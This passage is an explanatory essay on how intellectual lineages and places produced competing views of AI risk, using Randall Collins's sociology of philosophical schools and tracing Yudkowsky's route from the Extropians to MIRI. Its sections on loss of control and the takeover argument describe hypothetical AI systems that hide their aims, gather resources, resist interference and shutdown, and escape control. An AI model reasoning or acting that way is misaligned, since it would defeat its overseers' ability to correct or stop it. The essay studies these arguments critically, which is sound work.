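# How intellectual lineages and places shaped competing views of AI risk

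## What are the competing threat models, and what could keep them apart?

AI risk research studies how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm and how to prevent it. Despite years of argument, its researchers have never agreed on what the main danger is. Some expect a future system to escape human control. Others think people will gradually lose influence without any system rebelling. Some worry most about criminals and hostile states using AI, while others point to harm that AI is doing now. A further group expects courts, regulators and markets to cope with AI roughly as they coped with electricity. These views developed in different places, including the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge, the US East Coast, Seattle and the companies that build the systems.

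A threat model is an account of what could go wrong with AI, by what causal steps, and who or what is responsible. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) sort threat models by the source of the harm, so that each one points to interventions that would make the harm less likely. For example, a researcher who thinks the danger comes from a system's goals will study training, while one who thinks it comes from the police department that bought the system will study procurement and law.

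A lineage is a chain of teachers, students and close collaborators who pass on ideas and problems. People can belong to one without noticing it. A school is a group that shares problems, vocabulary and leaders and defines itself against rivals. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe something like a school forming. They write that people sceptical of catastrophic risk came together in 2024, especially during the fight over a California AI safety bill, while the opposing safety camp had much older roots.

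### Five accounts of the danger

Loss of control begins with misalignment, which means that a system behaves in ways its developers or users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this can happen. Developers may train a system towards an imperfect stand-in for the goal they have in mind, or the system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. In one experiment, an agent learned to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot; when researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Such a mistake is harmless in a weak system. But gathering resources, preserving itself and resisting interference would help a system reach almost any goal, so a capable one might do all three and hide its aims until nobody could stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky are the best-known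 proponents of this view. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies for the behaviours this scenario requires, such as strategic deception, and rates loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating grades the evidence and is not a probability. It covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it may be out of date.

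Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence without machines coordinating to seize power. In their view, economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. Payments for labour make up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that keep humans in charge will lose out to firms that don't. Workers will then lose income, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits will have little reason to listen to its citizens. The companies that gain can use their wealth to shape policies that might have slowed them down. No single actor is to blame, because everyone who gives way to competition contributes. People who hold this view typically come from AI safety research but think that aligning each system with its designers' intentions would not be enough.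 *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress.

Deliberate misuse starts with a person who wants to commit fraud, break into a network or build a biological weapon, and AI supplies skill that the person lacked. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which classifies risks by cause, separates misuse from misalignment because a misused system may work exactly as its designers intended. People who work on biosecurity and cybersecurity tend to start with misuse. Bengio and colleagues record that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

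Researchers who prioritize present harm start with systems already in use. A developer trains a model on the records of an unequal society, the model reproduces the inequality, and a police force, hospital or employer uses it to make decisions about people who cannot easily appeal. Jha and colleagues point out that much of this harm comes from incompetence, either because the model has learned shallow or biased associations or because its owners have given it a task that nobody could do well. Researchers with this view hold the people who build, buy and deploy these systems responsible. They typically publish at venues such as the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency.

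Narayanan and Kapoor argue that ordinary institutions can absorb AI's effects. Before much changes, better methods have to become products, people have to adopt the products, and organisations have to rearrange themselves. Each stage limits the speed of change and gives people chances to intervene. Factory owners, for example, had electric dynamos for decades before they redesigned their buildings around them and saw the gains in productivity. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect inequality, job losses in particular occupations and concentrated power, as after earlier technologies, but they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that the speed of human and organisational change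 will determine how quickly AI's effects arrive.

### Why the remedies collide

One person can take several of these threat models seriously at once, so the dispute is mostly about which to prioritize. The dispute is sharper because the remedies often conflict. Jha and colleagues give the example of work to stop language models from stating falsehoods as fact. Someone worried about misinformation would see this as progress, but someone worried about takeover would also see that it makes the system more competent, which may be a bad trade unless other precautions come with it.

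*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level ability or better. A misaligned system may disempower humanity, but an aligned one gives people with bad intentions a powerful tool, and some influential alignment techniques plausibly make it easier to misuse. The threat models conflict most over who should have access to the strongest AI systems. If the threat is an uncontrollable superintelligence, keeping those systems in a few hands looks sensible. Narayanan and Kapoor fear concentrated power more, and want to encourage competition and open release.

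### The communities

Two research communities hold most of these positions. The AI safety community is concerned mainly with misaligned, uncontrollable or catastrophically misused AI. The AI ethics community is concerned mainly with fairness, accountability and the social effects of deployed AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces safety research to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and ethics research to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Both communities use the word "alignment", but in Roytburg and Miller's reading, safety researchers mean a problem of control and ethics researchers mean a problem of justice.

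Communities and threat models match only loosely. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 3,550 papers and found growing concern about malicious use in both literatures, as well as shared worries about transparency and weak governance. The view of AI as normal technology does not fit neatly into either community. Its proponents share the ethics researchers' interest in institutions and deployment but are more hopeful about what the technology will do.

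The rationalist community and effective altruism are the two wider movements behind AI safety. The rationalist community is the network around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, centred on the San Francisco Bay Area. Effective altruism uses evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good, and it is a large source of money and staff for AI safety. According to Roytburg and Miller, its influence on the field comes from treating existential risk reduction as a moral priority. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

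### Evidence, incentives and networks

The most charitable explanation for why the disagreement has lasted is that the evidence is thin. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so reasonable people make different assumptions about what one would be like. If that is what divides them, both sides' estimates should move closer together once they see the same experimental results.

The two sides may not share the same cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view of the larger dispute. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reply to Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Alexander's crux was recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that makes AI better. Narayanan and Kapoor had barely mentioned it, because they thought that better technical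 design could not remove bottlenecks outside the system. Data on self-improvement would then have settled Alexander's question but not theirs. So the evidence explanation makes a fair prediction only about data that bear on a question both sides consider decisive. The cruxes may have become more similar since then. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan defends the normal-technology framework as correct unless some discontinuity arrives, and gives recursive self-improvement as the example.

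Incentives are a less flattering explanation. Researchers need salaries, grants and promotion, and it is easier to keep believing what an employer or funder rewards. If this explanation is right, researchers' views should change after their employer or funder does. A university critic who joins an AI company should become milder within a few years, and a researcher who starts getting grants from a foundation worried about extinction should become more worried about it. The best evidence would come from changes the researcher did not choose, such as a funder closing down, because someone who picks a new employer may have changed their mind first.

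The network explanation is that friends, teachers, housemates and co-authors influence which papers researchers hear about, which arguments seem respectable to them, and how much dissent would hurt them socially. If networks divide researchers, views should follow personal ties even when evidence and employer are held constant. For example, two researchers in the same laboratory who have read the same papers should each lean towards the views of their own friends.

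A single survey can rarely separate the three explanations. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The experts in the "tool" cluster knew less about alignment research. Perhaps reading more of it would change their minds, as the evidence explanation implies. But perhaps their jobs give them no reason to read it, or nobody they know passes it on. They may also have read a little, found it unconvincing and stopped, in which case their opinion would be the reason they know less.

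### Selection and influence

Even solid proof that connected people agree would not show how they came to agree. The cause could be selection, where the belief comes before the friendships, or influence, where the friendships come first. Selection occurs when a researcher in London who already believes that AI will probably escape human control moves to Berkeley to be near others who think the same. Influence occurs when a newcomer with no opinion on the matter arrives in Berkeley for an ordinary programming job, shares a house with people who argue about it most evenings, and after a year agrees with them.

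Suppose the house has ten residents and eight of them put loss of control first. All eight may have believed it before they moved in, or two may have believed it and persuaded the other six. A survey would find eight out of ten in both cases, and only dated records of what each person thought before and after arriving would tell them apart. If the unconvinced move out, the house also becomes more unanimous without anyone changing their mind, which from outside looks just like persuasion. One person can also be both drawn to the house by their views and persuaded there, moving in because of a mild worry and ending up certain.

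The difference matters for the network explanation because personal ties produce the disagreement between groups only under influence. Under selection, they sort people whom something else has already divided, though the sorting may well help keep them divided. A third possibility is that the housemates all work at one laboratory and have seen the same alarming results. Their agreement would then come from the evidence, so a fair test has to compare people with the same evidence and the same employer.

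### Why origins do not settle truth

Judging a claim true or false merely by where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi open the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) by tracing today's AI debates to the science fiction of the 1990s, and call it a scandal that this dream still shapes them. That origin is open to dispute, since Jha and colleagues date the worry about machines taking control at least to Alan Turing in 1951. But even if Farrell and Shalizi are right about the origin, whether a capable system would resist shutdown depends on how people build it and what it can do, and a novelist's guess about that could be correct. The same reasoning applies to AI ethics. That field's debt to critical theory has no bearing on whether a particular facial recognition system misidentifies some groups more often than others.

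The origins of researchers' views affect how much weight an outsider should give to their agreement. If a hundred researchers reached the same conclusion separately, their agreement reflects a hundred judgements, but if they all took it from the same two teachers and never checked it, it reflects closer to two. An outsider who learns that the conclusion spread this way should give less weight to the number of people who hold it, but the teachers' argument is no stronger or weaker as a result.

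## How does the sociology of philosophical schools explain lasting disagreement?

Philosophers have handed ideas from teacher to pupil for two and a half thousand years and still disagree about most of them, so their history may help explain why disputes last. Randall Collins, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, studied that history for about 25 years. Collins's *The Sociology of Philosophies* (1998) maps the ties among 136 major, 366 secondary and 2,152 minor philosophers in Asia and the West. Collins concluded that disagreement is how intellectual life normally works. Thinkers become known by opposing other thinkers, and at any one time a handful of camps gets nearly all the attention.

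### From a conversation to a school

Collins starts with face-to-face meetings in which people attend to the same thing, share a mood and fall into a common rhythm of speech and gesture, each of which strengthens the others. He calls such a meeting an interaction ritual, whether it is a funeral or a good seminar. People leave a successful one with emotional energy, his term for confidence, enthusiasm and the urge to take the initiative, while a dull or humiliating one drains it. Successful rituals also produce shared symbols, which *Emotional processes, collective behavior, and social movements*, a review of research on gatherings and demonstrations, describes as emblems of the group's identity. In a seminar, the emblems are ideas, phrases and the names of admired thinkers, and a member who hears an outsider mock one is likely to take it personally.

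When philosophers write alone, they continue earlier conversations in their heads, imagining an audience to impress and opponents to refute. Even their solitary work therefore depends on whom they have met.

Teachers pass energy and symbols to pupils, and contemporaries pass them to each other in circles of friends and rivals. Collins (2002), in *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes*, argues that doctrine is less useful to the pupils of eminent teachers than learning what it is like to be at the centre of the action and getting a quick sense of where the next argument will open up. But a pupil who only repeats the teacher will never have an independent reputation, so the most ambitious pupils tend to break away, and one lineage can produce enemies. Rudolf Carnap and Martin Heidegger, for example, both studied under Heinrich Rickert, but they became leading figures in logical positivism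 and existentialism, two movements that in the 1930s each stood for what the other thought most meaningless in philosophy.

A circle that lasts usually has both an intellectual leader, who supplies the doctrine and becomes its symbol, and an organisational leader, who finds the money, the meeting place and the posts. Marin Mersenne, a friar, brought René Descartes together with his critics. Similarly, Johann Gottlieb Fichte's organising did much to establish Immanuel Kant as the great philosopher of the age. Occasionally one person fills both roles, as Goethe did.

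### The law of small numbers

An intellectual community can follow only a limited number of positions at once. Collins calls this field of attention the attention space. His best-known claim, the law of small numbers, is that in creative periods between three and six schools reproduce themselves for more than one or two generations of about 33 years each.

The lower limit exists because schools need opponents. Thinkers define their positions by what they deny, so a lone school has nothing to argue against. In Collins's histories, philosophy stagnates when a single school dominates. Two opposed schools tend to attract a third that offers a compromise or rejects both.

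The upper limit exists because a philosopher who wants followers has to show how a position differs from its rivals, and so must know those rivals fairly well. A 1999 review of the book in The New York Review of Books accepts this reasoning and suggests that someone developing their own ideas can keep track of only about two or three other positions. Bertrand Russell, for example, argued against the idealists, Henri Bergson and the pragmatists, but showed no awareness of Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. When more than six schools compete, some fail to recruit pupils and die out.

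Good ideas can lose out this way. Arthur Schopenhauer had studied with Fichte and had excellent connections, but he lectured at Berlin in 1820, just as Hegel was becoming the most popular philosopher. Listeners took Schopenhauer's philosophy for another variant of Fichte's and ignored it. He became famous only in the 1850s and 1860s, when a reaction against Hegel had made room for him. His arguments had been available for decades by then, and the delay is hard to explain if philosophers simply adopt the best argument they know of.

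Collins also finds that thinkers who merely settle questions get less attention than those who open new lines of argument, which give colleagues more to do. Even a sincere philosopher can work in a community where nobody becomes known for agreeing. His theory therefore differs from a simple explanation based on bias or money, and it implies that well-informed people with secure jobs would still sort themselves into camps.

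### What money and institutions do

Collins argues that outside forces influence philosophy greatly but indirectly. Political and economic changes first strengthen or weaken the institutions that support thinkers, such as monasteries, courts, universities and publishers. The thinkers then regroup to fill the space that is left. He thinks an observer can learn little about a school's doctrine from who pays for it, because philosophers write mainly against other philosophers.

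Philosophical schools regroup by splitting when they are strong and uniting when they are weak. When German professors remade their universities around research at the start of the nineteenth century, the Idealists who led the reform had room for more than one doctrine, and they divided into the rival systems of Fichte, Schelling, Hegel and others. Thomists and Scotists, followers of Thomas Aquinas and Duns Scotus, had been bitter rivals for centuries, but Francisco Suárez combined the two in a single system in the early seventeenth century, as Descartes and the other new thinkers were pushing medieval scholasticism aside. The last pagan philosophers of the Roman world united in much the same way when Christianity was gaining political support.

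Between such upheavals, well-funded schools can hold out for a very long time, and Collins compares them to fortresses. In the Greek world, Platonists, Aristotelians, Stoics and Epicureans, each with their own property and income, argued for centuries and refined their views without giving up their basic positions. The late medieval universities were similar, since each school excluded its rivals from the curriculum wherever it was in charge. A system of ideas has many parts that its defenders can adjust, so they usually respond to a good objection by repairing the system. Collins claims that a materially secure school can survive any amount of criticism and falls when the whole set of institutions around it changes. That is probably too strong as a universal claim, but it fits his cases well.

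### The exception: rapid-discovery science

Natural science was much like philosophy until about 1600, when researchers in some fields began to settle questions and leave them behind. Collins calls the new pattern rapid-discovery science. He attributes the change to research equipment rather than to observation, since people had already made careful observations for centuries. Each generation of instruments led to the next and reliably produced phenomena that nobody had seen before. In a review of *The Sociology of Philosophies*, Ralph Schroeder writes that small groups of researchers could then find new things, close the dispute and move on.

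Scientists can be as competitive as philosophers. But a physicist who spends twenty years defending an old theory misses the discoveries that would have made a reputation. Scientists still compete at the research front, where nobody yet knows the answer, and they typically quarrel over who found something first. Collins thinks the social sciences lack this pattern because they have no comparable lineage of instruments.

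### What the theory predicts for AI risk

Suppose several laboratories test powerful AI systems for resistance to being shut down, and none resists. If AI risk research resembles a rapid-discovery science, researchers who predicted resistance will modify or drop the claim within a few years, because defending it would keep them from pursuing the next result. If the field resembles philosophy, they will reply that the systems were too weak or were hiding their intentions. If the systems had resisted, their critics would have found similar replies. These replies might be correct, but if both camps repeated them after every experiment and kept their positions, that pattern would mark the field as similar to philosophy.

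If AI risk follows the pattern seen in philosophy, a few threat models should persist for decades, and the best-funded school should divide. There are already signs of such a division, since the idea of gradual disempowerment came largely out of AI safety research, which effective altruism helps to fund. Collins would also expect some of the sharpest quarrels to be between neighbouring schools. In 1970s sociology, the bitterest fights over a new movement called ethnomethodology were with its closest predecessors, the symbolic interactionists, who complained that its claims were absurd and also that they had made the same claims first.

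Collins expects schools that lose support to form alliances. The sceptics who came together over California's AI safety bill look like an example, but Collins also thinks that political conflicts tend to reduce to two sides at the moment of crisis, whatever the funding. The California case fits both ideas, so it is weak evidence for either. A better test would record each group's money and jobs before checking whether it split or merged, so that a group isn't called strong just because it split.

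AI risk probably contains both patterns. Machine learning has the kind of equipment Collins had in mind, since researchers can build on one another's models and run the same test on each new system. Questions about what existing systems do could therefore be settled quickly. But nobody has an instrument for finding out how a state would treat citizens whose labour it no longer needed, so that argument could go on for generations. New models arrive every few months, but this does not make the whole field a rapid-discovery science, because they do not settle every dispute. A more capable model would not by itself settle the dispute over AI as normal technology, for example, because that dispute is about how fast institutions can change.

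The number of schools is a poor test of Collins's law for now, because the law concerns networks that outlast thirty years, and AI risk research in its present form is about one generation old. Five threat models in 2026 are compatible with the law, but nine would have been too. Collins himself has called his formulations of the law primitive and said that they need to take time into account, since a young field can have many contenders that later disappear.

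### How well the theory holds up

Collins ranks philosophers by the number of pages they get in later histories of philosophy, and finds that the highest-ranked ones have the most ties to other philosophers. Some of this link may come from how historians write, because they often organise their books around schools and influences, where a thinker with famous pupils fits more easily than a recluse. *In Search of an Alternative Sociology of Philosophy* (Fuller, 2000) raises a related objection. Collins's main data are professional histories from the twentieth century, so in Fuller's view he reproduces the profession's own picture of itself.

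Collins argues in his defence that an idea counts as creative only because it holds other people's interest, and that no measure of greatness exists outside history. This is reasonable for explaining fame, but less useful for judging whether good arguments tend to win, because measuring ideas by the interest they hold cannot distinguish a forgotten good argument from a forgotten bad one.

The New York reviewer found most of the rankings sensible, partly because Collins used detailed scholarly histories, but thought some were odd. Collins makes Herbert Spencer a major philosopher, though experts never took Spencer seriously. He needs two major figures in every generation, so he has to promote Anaximander, though only one sentence of Anaximander's writing survives. He ranks Giambattista Vico in Naples and Bernard Bolzano in Prague as secondary, but the reviewer considers both major philosophers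 who had nobody of similar stature nearby to argue with. Still, a few isolated thinkers do little to weaken Collins's claim, which is about what usually happens.

The number of schools and the boundaries between philosophical communities both depend heavily on who classifies them. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books suggests that the figure of six came from the traditional lists of Indian and Chinese philosophy, each of which names six classical schools. The reviewer usually counts no more than three in any one country or language of the modern West. Collins divides European philosophy into ancient, medieval and modern communities but treats China as one, although Chinese philosophy has a gap of about four centuries, at least as long as the one between ancient and medieval Europe.

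Schools of thought on AI risk can also be counted in different ways. An observer could count two, safety and ethics, or five, one for each threat model, or four by merging gradual disempowerment with loss of control. Anyone who knows the law in advance can find a count that fits it, so the claims about splitting, merging and surviving criticism deserve more weight than the number.

The reviewer mainly objects that Collins leaves out what philosophers actually argue, and compares the book to a learned study of opera "written by a man who has been deaf since birth". In the reviewer's view, Russell and his colleague G. E. Moore attacked idealism because they thought it was false, not because they needed something to attack. Schroeder partly disagrees, finding Collins much more interested in the content of philosophies than earlier sociologists of knowledge were. Collins also grants that disappointed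 rivals believe what they say, and he argues that the more committed people are to an idea, the harder they find it to separate its merits from the recognition they think they deserve.

That answers the charge of cynicism, but the theory cannot explain why the bold new position on AI was that a superintelligence would escape control, when other bold claims would have attracted attention too. It can explain only why there was room for such a position, and perhaps who was well placed to take it. To explain the position's content, a historian has to look at the arguments and at what the people who made them had read.

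*What Collins's The Sociology of Philosophies Says about Sociological Theory*, an article in a sociology journal, praises Collins's account of conflict but calls his notion of emotions vague and objects that he ignores how people interpret what happens to them. For example, two students can leave the same seminar with different ideas of who won the argument. Collins's evidence is also historical, so it cannot isolate the effect of connections, as formal models of belief in networks try to do.

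### Can a forum replace a room?

The emotional part matters here because some of the communities that worry about AI, most obviously LessWrong, grew up partly online. In *The Sociology of Philosophies*, Collins argued that print and e-mail had not changed the need for thinkers to meet in person. Collins (2011), in *Interaction Rituals and the New Electronic Media*, returns to the question and asks whether online contact creates new kinds of solidarity, creates none, or works like a meeting but more weakly. He thinks the evidence favours the last. People in conversation adjust to each other within tenths of a second, which no exchange of written messages can match. Mobile phone users also talk most with people they already see in person, so the phone adds to friendships they already have.

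Collins was careful about how much this showed, because hardly anyone lives entirely online, good comparisons were missing, and a bad meeting may create less solidarity than a good exchange of messages. In *Social distancing as a critical test of the micro-sociology of solidarity*, Collins (2020) used the mass separation of people during the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment, looking at family life, remote schooling and remote work. In *Sociology of Masks and Social Distancing* (2020), a blog post from that summer, he still wrote that the earlier research on the whole showed electronic media supplementing meetings without replacing them.

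Others are less sure. Paul DiMaggio, Clark Bernier and colleagues examined online interaction in large corporations for a chapter of *Ritual, Emotion, Violence*, a collection of studies on Collins's work. Their results suggest that such interaction can, under some circumstances, build solidarity much as meetings do. But employees of one company already have much in common, so the results might not apply to strangers on a public forum. *Beyond Bodily Co-Presence*, which comes closer to that situation, followed six players of the online game World of Warcraft for two months to test and develop Collins's theory. It criticises the habit of treating online contact as a weak substitute for physical contact. A study of six players can show that strong online rituals are possible, but not how common they are.

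If Collins is right, people who only read a forum should hold its ideas less firmly than people who also go to its meetings, and the most enthusiastic readers should want to move closer to one another. People in different cities would then continue to hold different views of AI risk even though they can all download the same papers. If DiMaggio and colleagues' result extends to public forums, a school could form among people who have never lived in the same city. Comparing readers with people who attend meetings would not be enough to decide between the two accounts, because any difference could be due to who chooses to attend.

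Distance also affects how rivals treat each other. Collins notes that people find it easier to insult someone they cannot see, and that either side can end an online quarrel by cutting the connection. In his histories, rival thinkers were most courteous where their networks crossed in one place and nobody had a separate base to retreat to. In eleventh- and twelfth-century Spain, Muslim and Jewish scholars served the same small courts, and the philosophers Averroës and Maimonides came out of the same network at Córdoba. On this account, researchers from rival AI camps who share a department should be politer to each other than those who meet only on social media, though they may disagree just as much.

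## How did Bay Area rationalists come to put loss of control first?

The rationalists of the San Francisco Bay Area are probably the people best known for expecting an AI takeover. Their leading thinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to that view before he had a community there, when he belonged to a group of mailing lists where most people wanted superintelligence as soon as possible.

### From the Extropians to LessWrong

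Transhumanists want people to use technology to escape biological limits, including ageing and death. Timelines' *Timeline of transhumanism* places the first self-described transhumanist meetings at the University of California, Los Angeles, in the 1980s. In the late 1980s the British philosopher Max More developed Extropianism, an especially optimistic version of transhumanism. Most Extropians were libertarians. Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?* reports that they were enthusiastic about private law and digital money, and loathed the US drug regulator for what they called its "safety fascism". Several people who later wrote about AI risk were on the Extropian email list, including the economist Robin Hanson, Nick Bostrom and a teenage Yudkowsky.

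Transhumanists never agreed on what would bring the future about. Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, a history named after an essay that Yudkowsky first drafted in 1996, finds three liberal ideas behind their forecasts: the unlimited freedom of individuals to remake themselves, the market's ability to organise knowledge, and the rational adding-up of everyone's interests over the long term. Part of this split survives in debates about AI risk. Hanson expects competition and trade to shape advanced AI, while Yudkowsky spent years looking for the right goal to give a single machine.

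Yudkowsky's own mailing list, SL4, began in February 2000 for people who already took superintelligence seriously. That July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta with Sabine Atkins and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he had met on the Extropians' list. The institute meant to build a superintelligence itself. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the institute's official purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" and records that the institute began developing a programming language for the job.

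At first Yudkowsky treated friendliness as a precaution. He had reasoned that if moral truths exist, a superintelligence would probably discover them, and that if none exist, nothing of value could be lost. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how he gave up this view. He was planning a science-fiction story about something like an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that has no mind but forces events towards a chosen result. In one of his thought experiments, a man asks the pump to get his mother far away from a burning building, and a gas explosion hurls her body into the air. Yudkowsky compared such a device with natural selection and human intelligence and decided that all three were optimisation processes, which push the future into a narrow range of outcomes that need not be good. He then concluded that an AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity while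 turning everything in reach into computers and stored energy that nobody would use.

LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* dates this change of mind to between 2000 and 2003. Yudkowsky says he isn't sure of the year, and one reader remembered most of it happening about a year earlier than he said. All these dates fall before the institute moved to the Bay Area in February 2005, so his later neighbours cannot have persuaded him. In the Bay Area, the institute found donors, recruits, and an audience at Stanford for its first public conference in 2006. Gleiberman's working paper on effective altruism treats the turn from transhumanist optimism to safety as a strategy. In Yudkowsky's case it looks more like a sincere change of mind, though the main evidence is his own account.

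Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, with support from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and Yudkowsky wrote there almost daily. In February 2009 Yudkowsky used his posts to start LessWrong, and that April he finished the Sequences, a long series of essays on rationality, science and AI. He had wanted to write something like this since at least 2003, when he told SL4 that a book on rationality might attract the brilliant programmers he needed. The plan seems to have worked, judging by the report for 2009 from Yudkowsky's institute. Timelines quotes the report as calling LessWrong a key place for recruitment and saying that many of the institute's visiting fellows had first heard of it there.

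These recruits are hard to classify as cases of selection or influence. Someone who moved to Berkeley after reading the Sequences already agreed with many of the people there, which looks like selection, but may have been persuaded by the essays before moving. The institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Anders Sandberg, an Oxford researcher and transhumanist quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2022), credits Yudkowsky's thinking about AI with leading to the formation of the AI safety community.

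### The argument for takeover

The argument begins with the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's name for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Being able to predict the results of actions doesn't by itself make one result preferable to another. For example, a programmer can make a strong chess program just as good at losing by reversing the sign of its score. In a blog post named after Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson calls the thesis one of the crucial underpinnings of the book's case.

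Some philosophers reply that a wise enough mind would recognise moral truths and act on them, as Yudkowsky once thought. A more practical objection is that the thesis only describes what is possible. Developers train language models on human writing rather than picking their goals at random, and systems made that way may usually end up with fairly decent aims. Yudkowsky's side answers that a system can understand what people want without wanting it too. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton made the same point in Toronto in November 2026 and called this gap the central difficulty.

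The next step is instrumental convergence, the claim that resources and self-preservation help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out an influential version in 2008. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved a related theorem showing that, in simple decision problems with certain symmetries, the best policy for most possible goals tends to keep options open, and being switched off closes nearly all of them. But the goals that training produces may not resemble most possible goals, and training rarely finds the best policy. The claim also matters less for a system with a small, short-term goal, such as translating a letter by noon, because extra resources would help it little.

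Finally, self-improvement may be fast. Suppose an AI needs twelve months to design a successor twice as capable, that successor needs six months to do the same, and the next needs three. If this pattern continues, the total time never exceeds 24 months, however many doublings there are. More generally, if the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, an endless series of doublings takes T/(1 − r) when r is less than 1. If r is greater than 1, because each advance is harder to find than the last, progress slows down. Physical limits would eventually stop the doublings in either case, but perhaps only far above human ability.

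None of this proves that developers will give a system the wrong goal. Yudkowsky therefore adds that human values are so complicated that a slightly wrong goal could still be a disaster. The danger is much greater if AI improves very quickly, because people may have no chance to correct their first serious mistake. If it improves slowly, they can notice a bad goal in a weak system and fix it. This is why people who accept most of the argument have spent so long arguing about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

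### Ideal agents

The rationalists inherited much of their way of reasoning from decision theory. The standard theory describes an agent that gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences obey a few consistency rules acts as if maximising expected utility. Someone who breaks the rules by preferring apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples will pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with. Yudkowsky and others inferred that a very capable AI would avoid such losses and so behave like a utility maximiser. This let them study the ideal agent before anyone had built such an AI.

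Readers attacked this idea in the comments on *My Naturalistic Awakening*. One of them, Roko, objected that many minds do not maximise anything, and that nobody had shown that a mind able to rewrite itself would become a maximiser. He gave the example of a program that switches forever between two states, A and B. If utility depends on the world's current state, the program is not a maximiser, because it keeps leaving whichever state it should prefer. Another reader answered that the program could place a high utility on switching. Roko replied that if whole histories can have utilities, every possible agent is trivially a utility maximiser. This is a serious problem for the inference, because a description that fits a thermostat and a superintelligence equally well gives no reason to expect either to seize power. The argument therefore needs further evidence that real systems will pursue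 simple, long-range goals in the outside world. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed a similar objection in 2018.

Bayesian reasoning, which treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule as evidence comes in, made it respectable to put a number on something nobody had ever seen. Critics think it also made guesses look more solid than they were. Thought experiments have a similar weakness. The Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that grants exactly what someone specifies, shows clearly how a wish can go wrong, but a language model trained on millions of requests can usually infer what people mean.

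### Hanson and Yudkowsky on speed

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in a long series of posts on Overcoming Bias, which MIRI later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for an AI suddenly improving itself.) Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose tools are good at improving one another. It keeps its improvements secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

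Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who realised in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and led a skilled team that did so. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and his team was breaking up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved Engelbart, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. So he asked why a small team of AI minds should do any better than UberTool.

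Yudkowsky replied that the right comparison was the evolution of the human brain. He thought brains had taken over the world, while Engelbart had not, because each gain in brains fed more directly into the next. Engelbart's team got better tools but still had the same brains, whereas an AI that improves its own design also improves the designer. Hanson wasn't convinced that AI had more of this advantage than a team of people with good tools. He also thought success had become less concentrated over history. Life on Earth seems to descend from a single winner, but farming and industry spread to many competitors, partly because information leaked.

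Hanson and Yudkowsky reasoned from different reference classes. Hanson used the economic history of innovations, while Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI differed from nearly all of them in the one respect that mattered. Nothing available in 2008 could have settled which comparison was right.

So far, Hanson's predictions about how AI would be built have been more accurate than Yudkowsky's. Language models came from several large companies that copy one another and use enormous amounts of text and computing power, not from a few people with a deep theory. But Hanson also expected computer simulations of human brains to arrive first, which now looks unlikely. And AI has begun to do much of the work of improving AI, which Yudkowsky thought would distinguish it from Engelbart's mouse.

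### Yudkowsky and Christiano on sudden change

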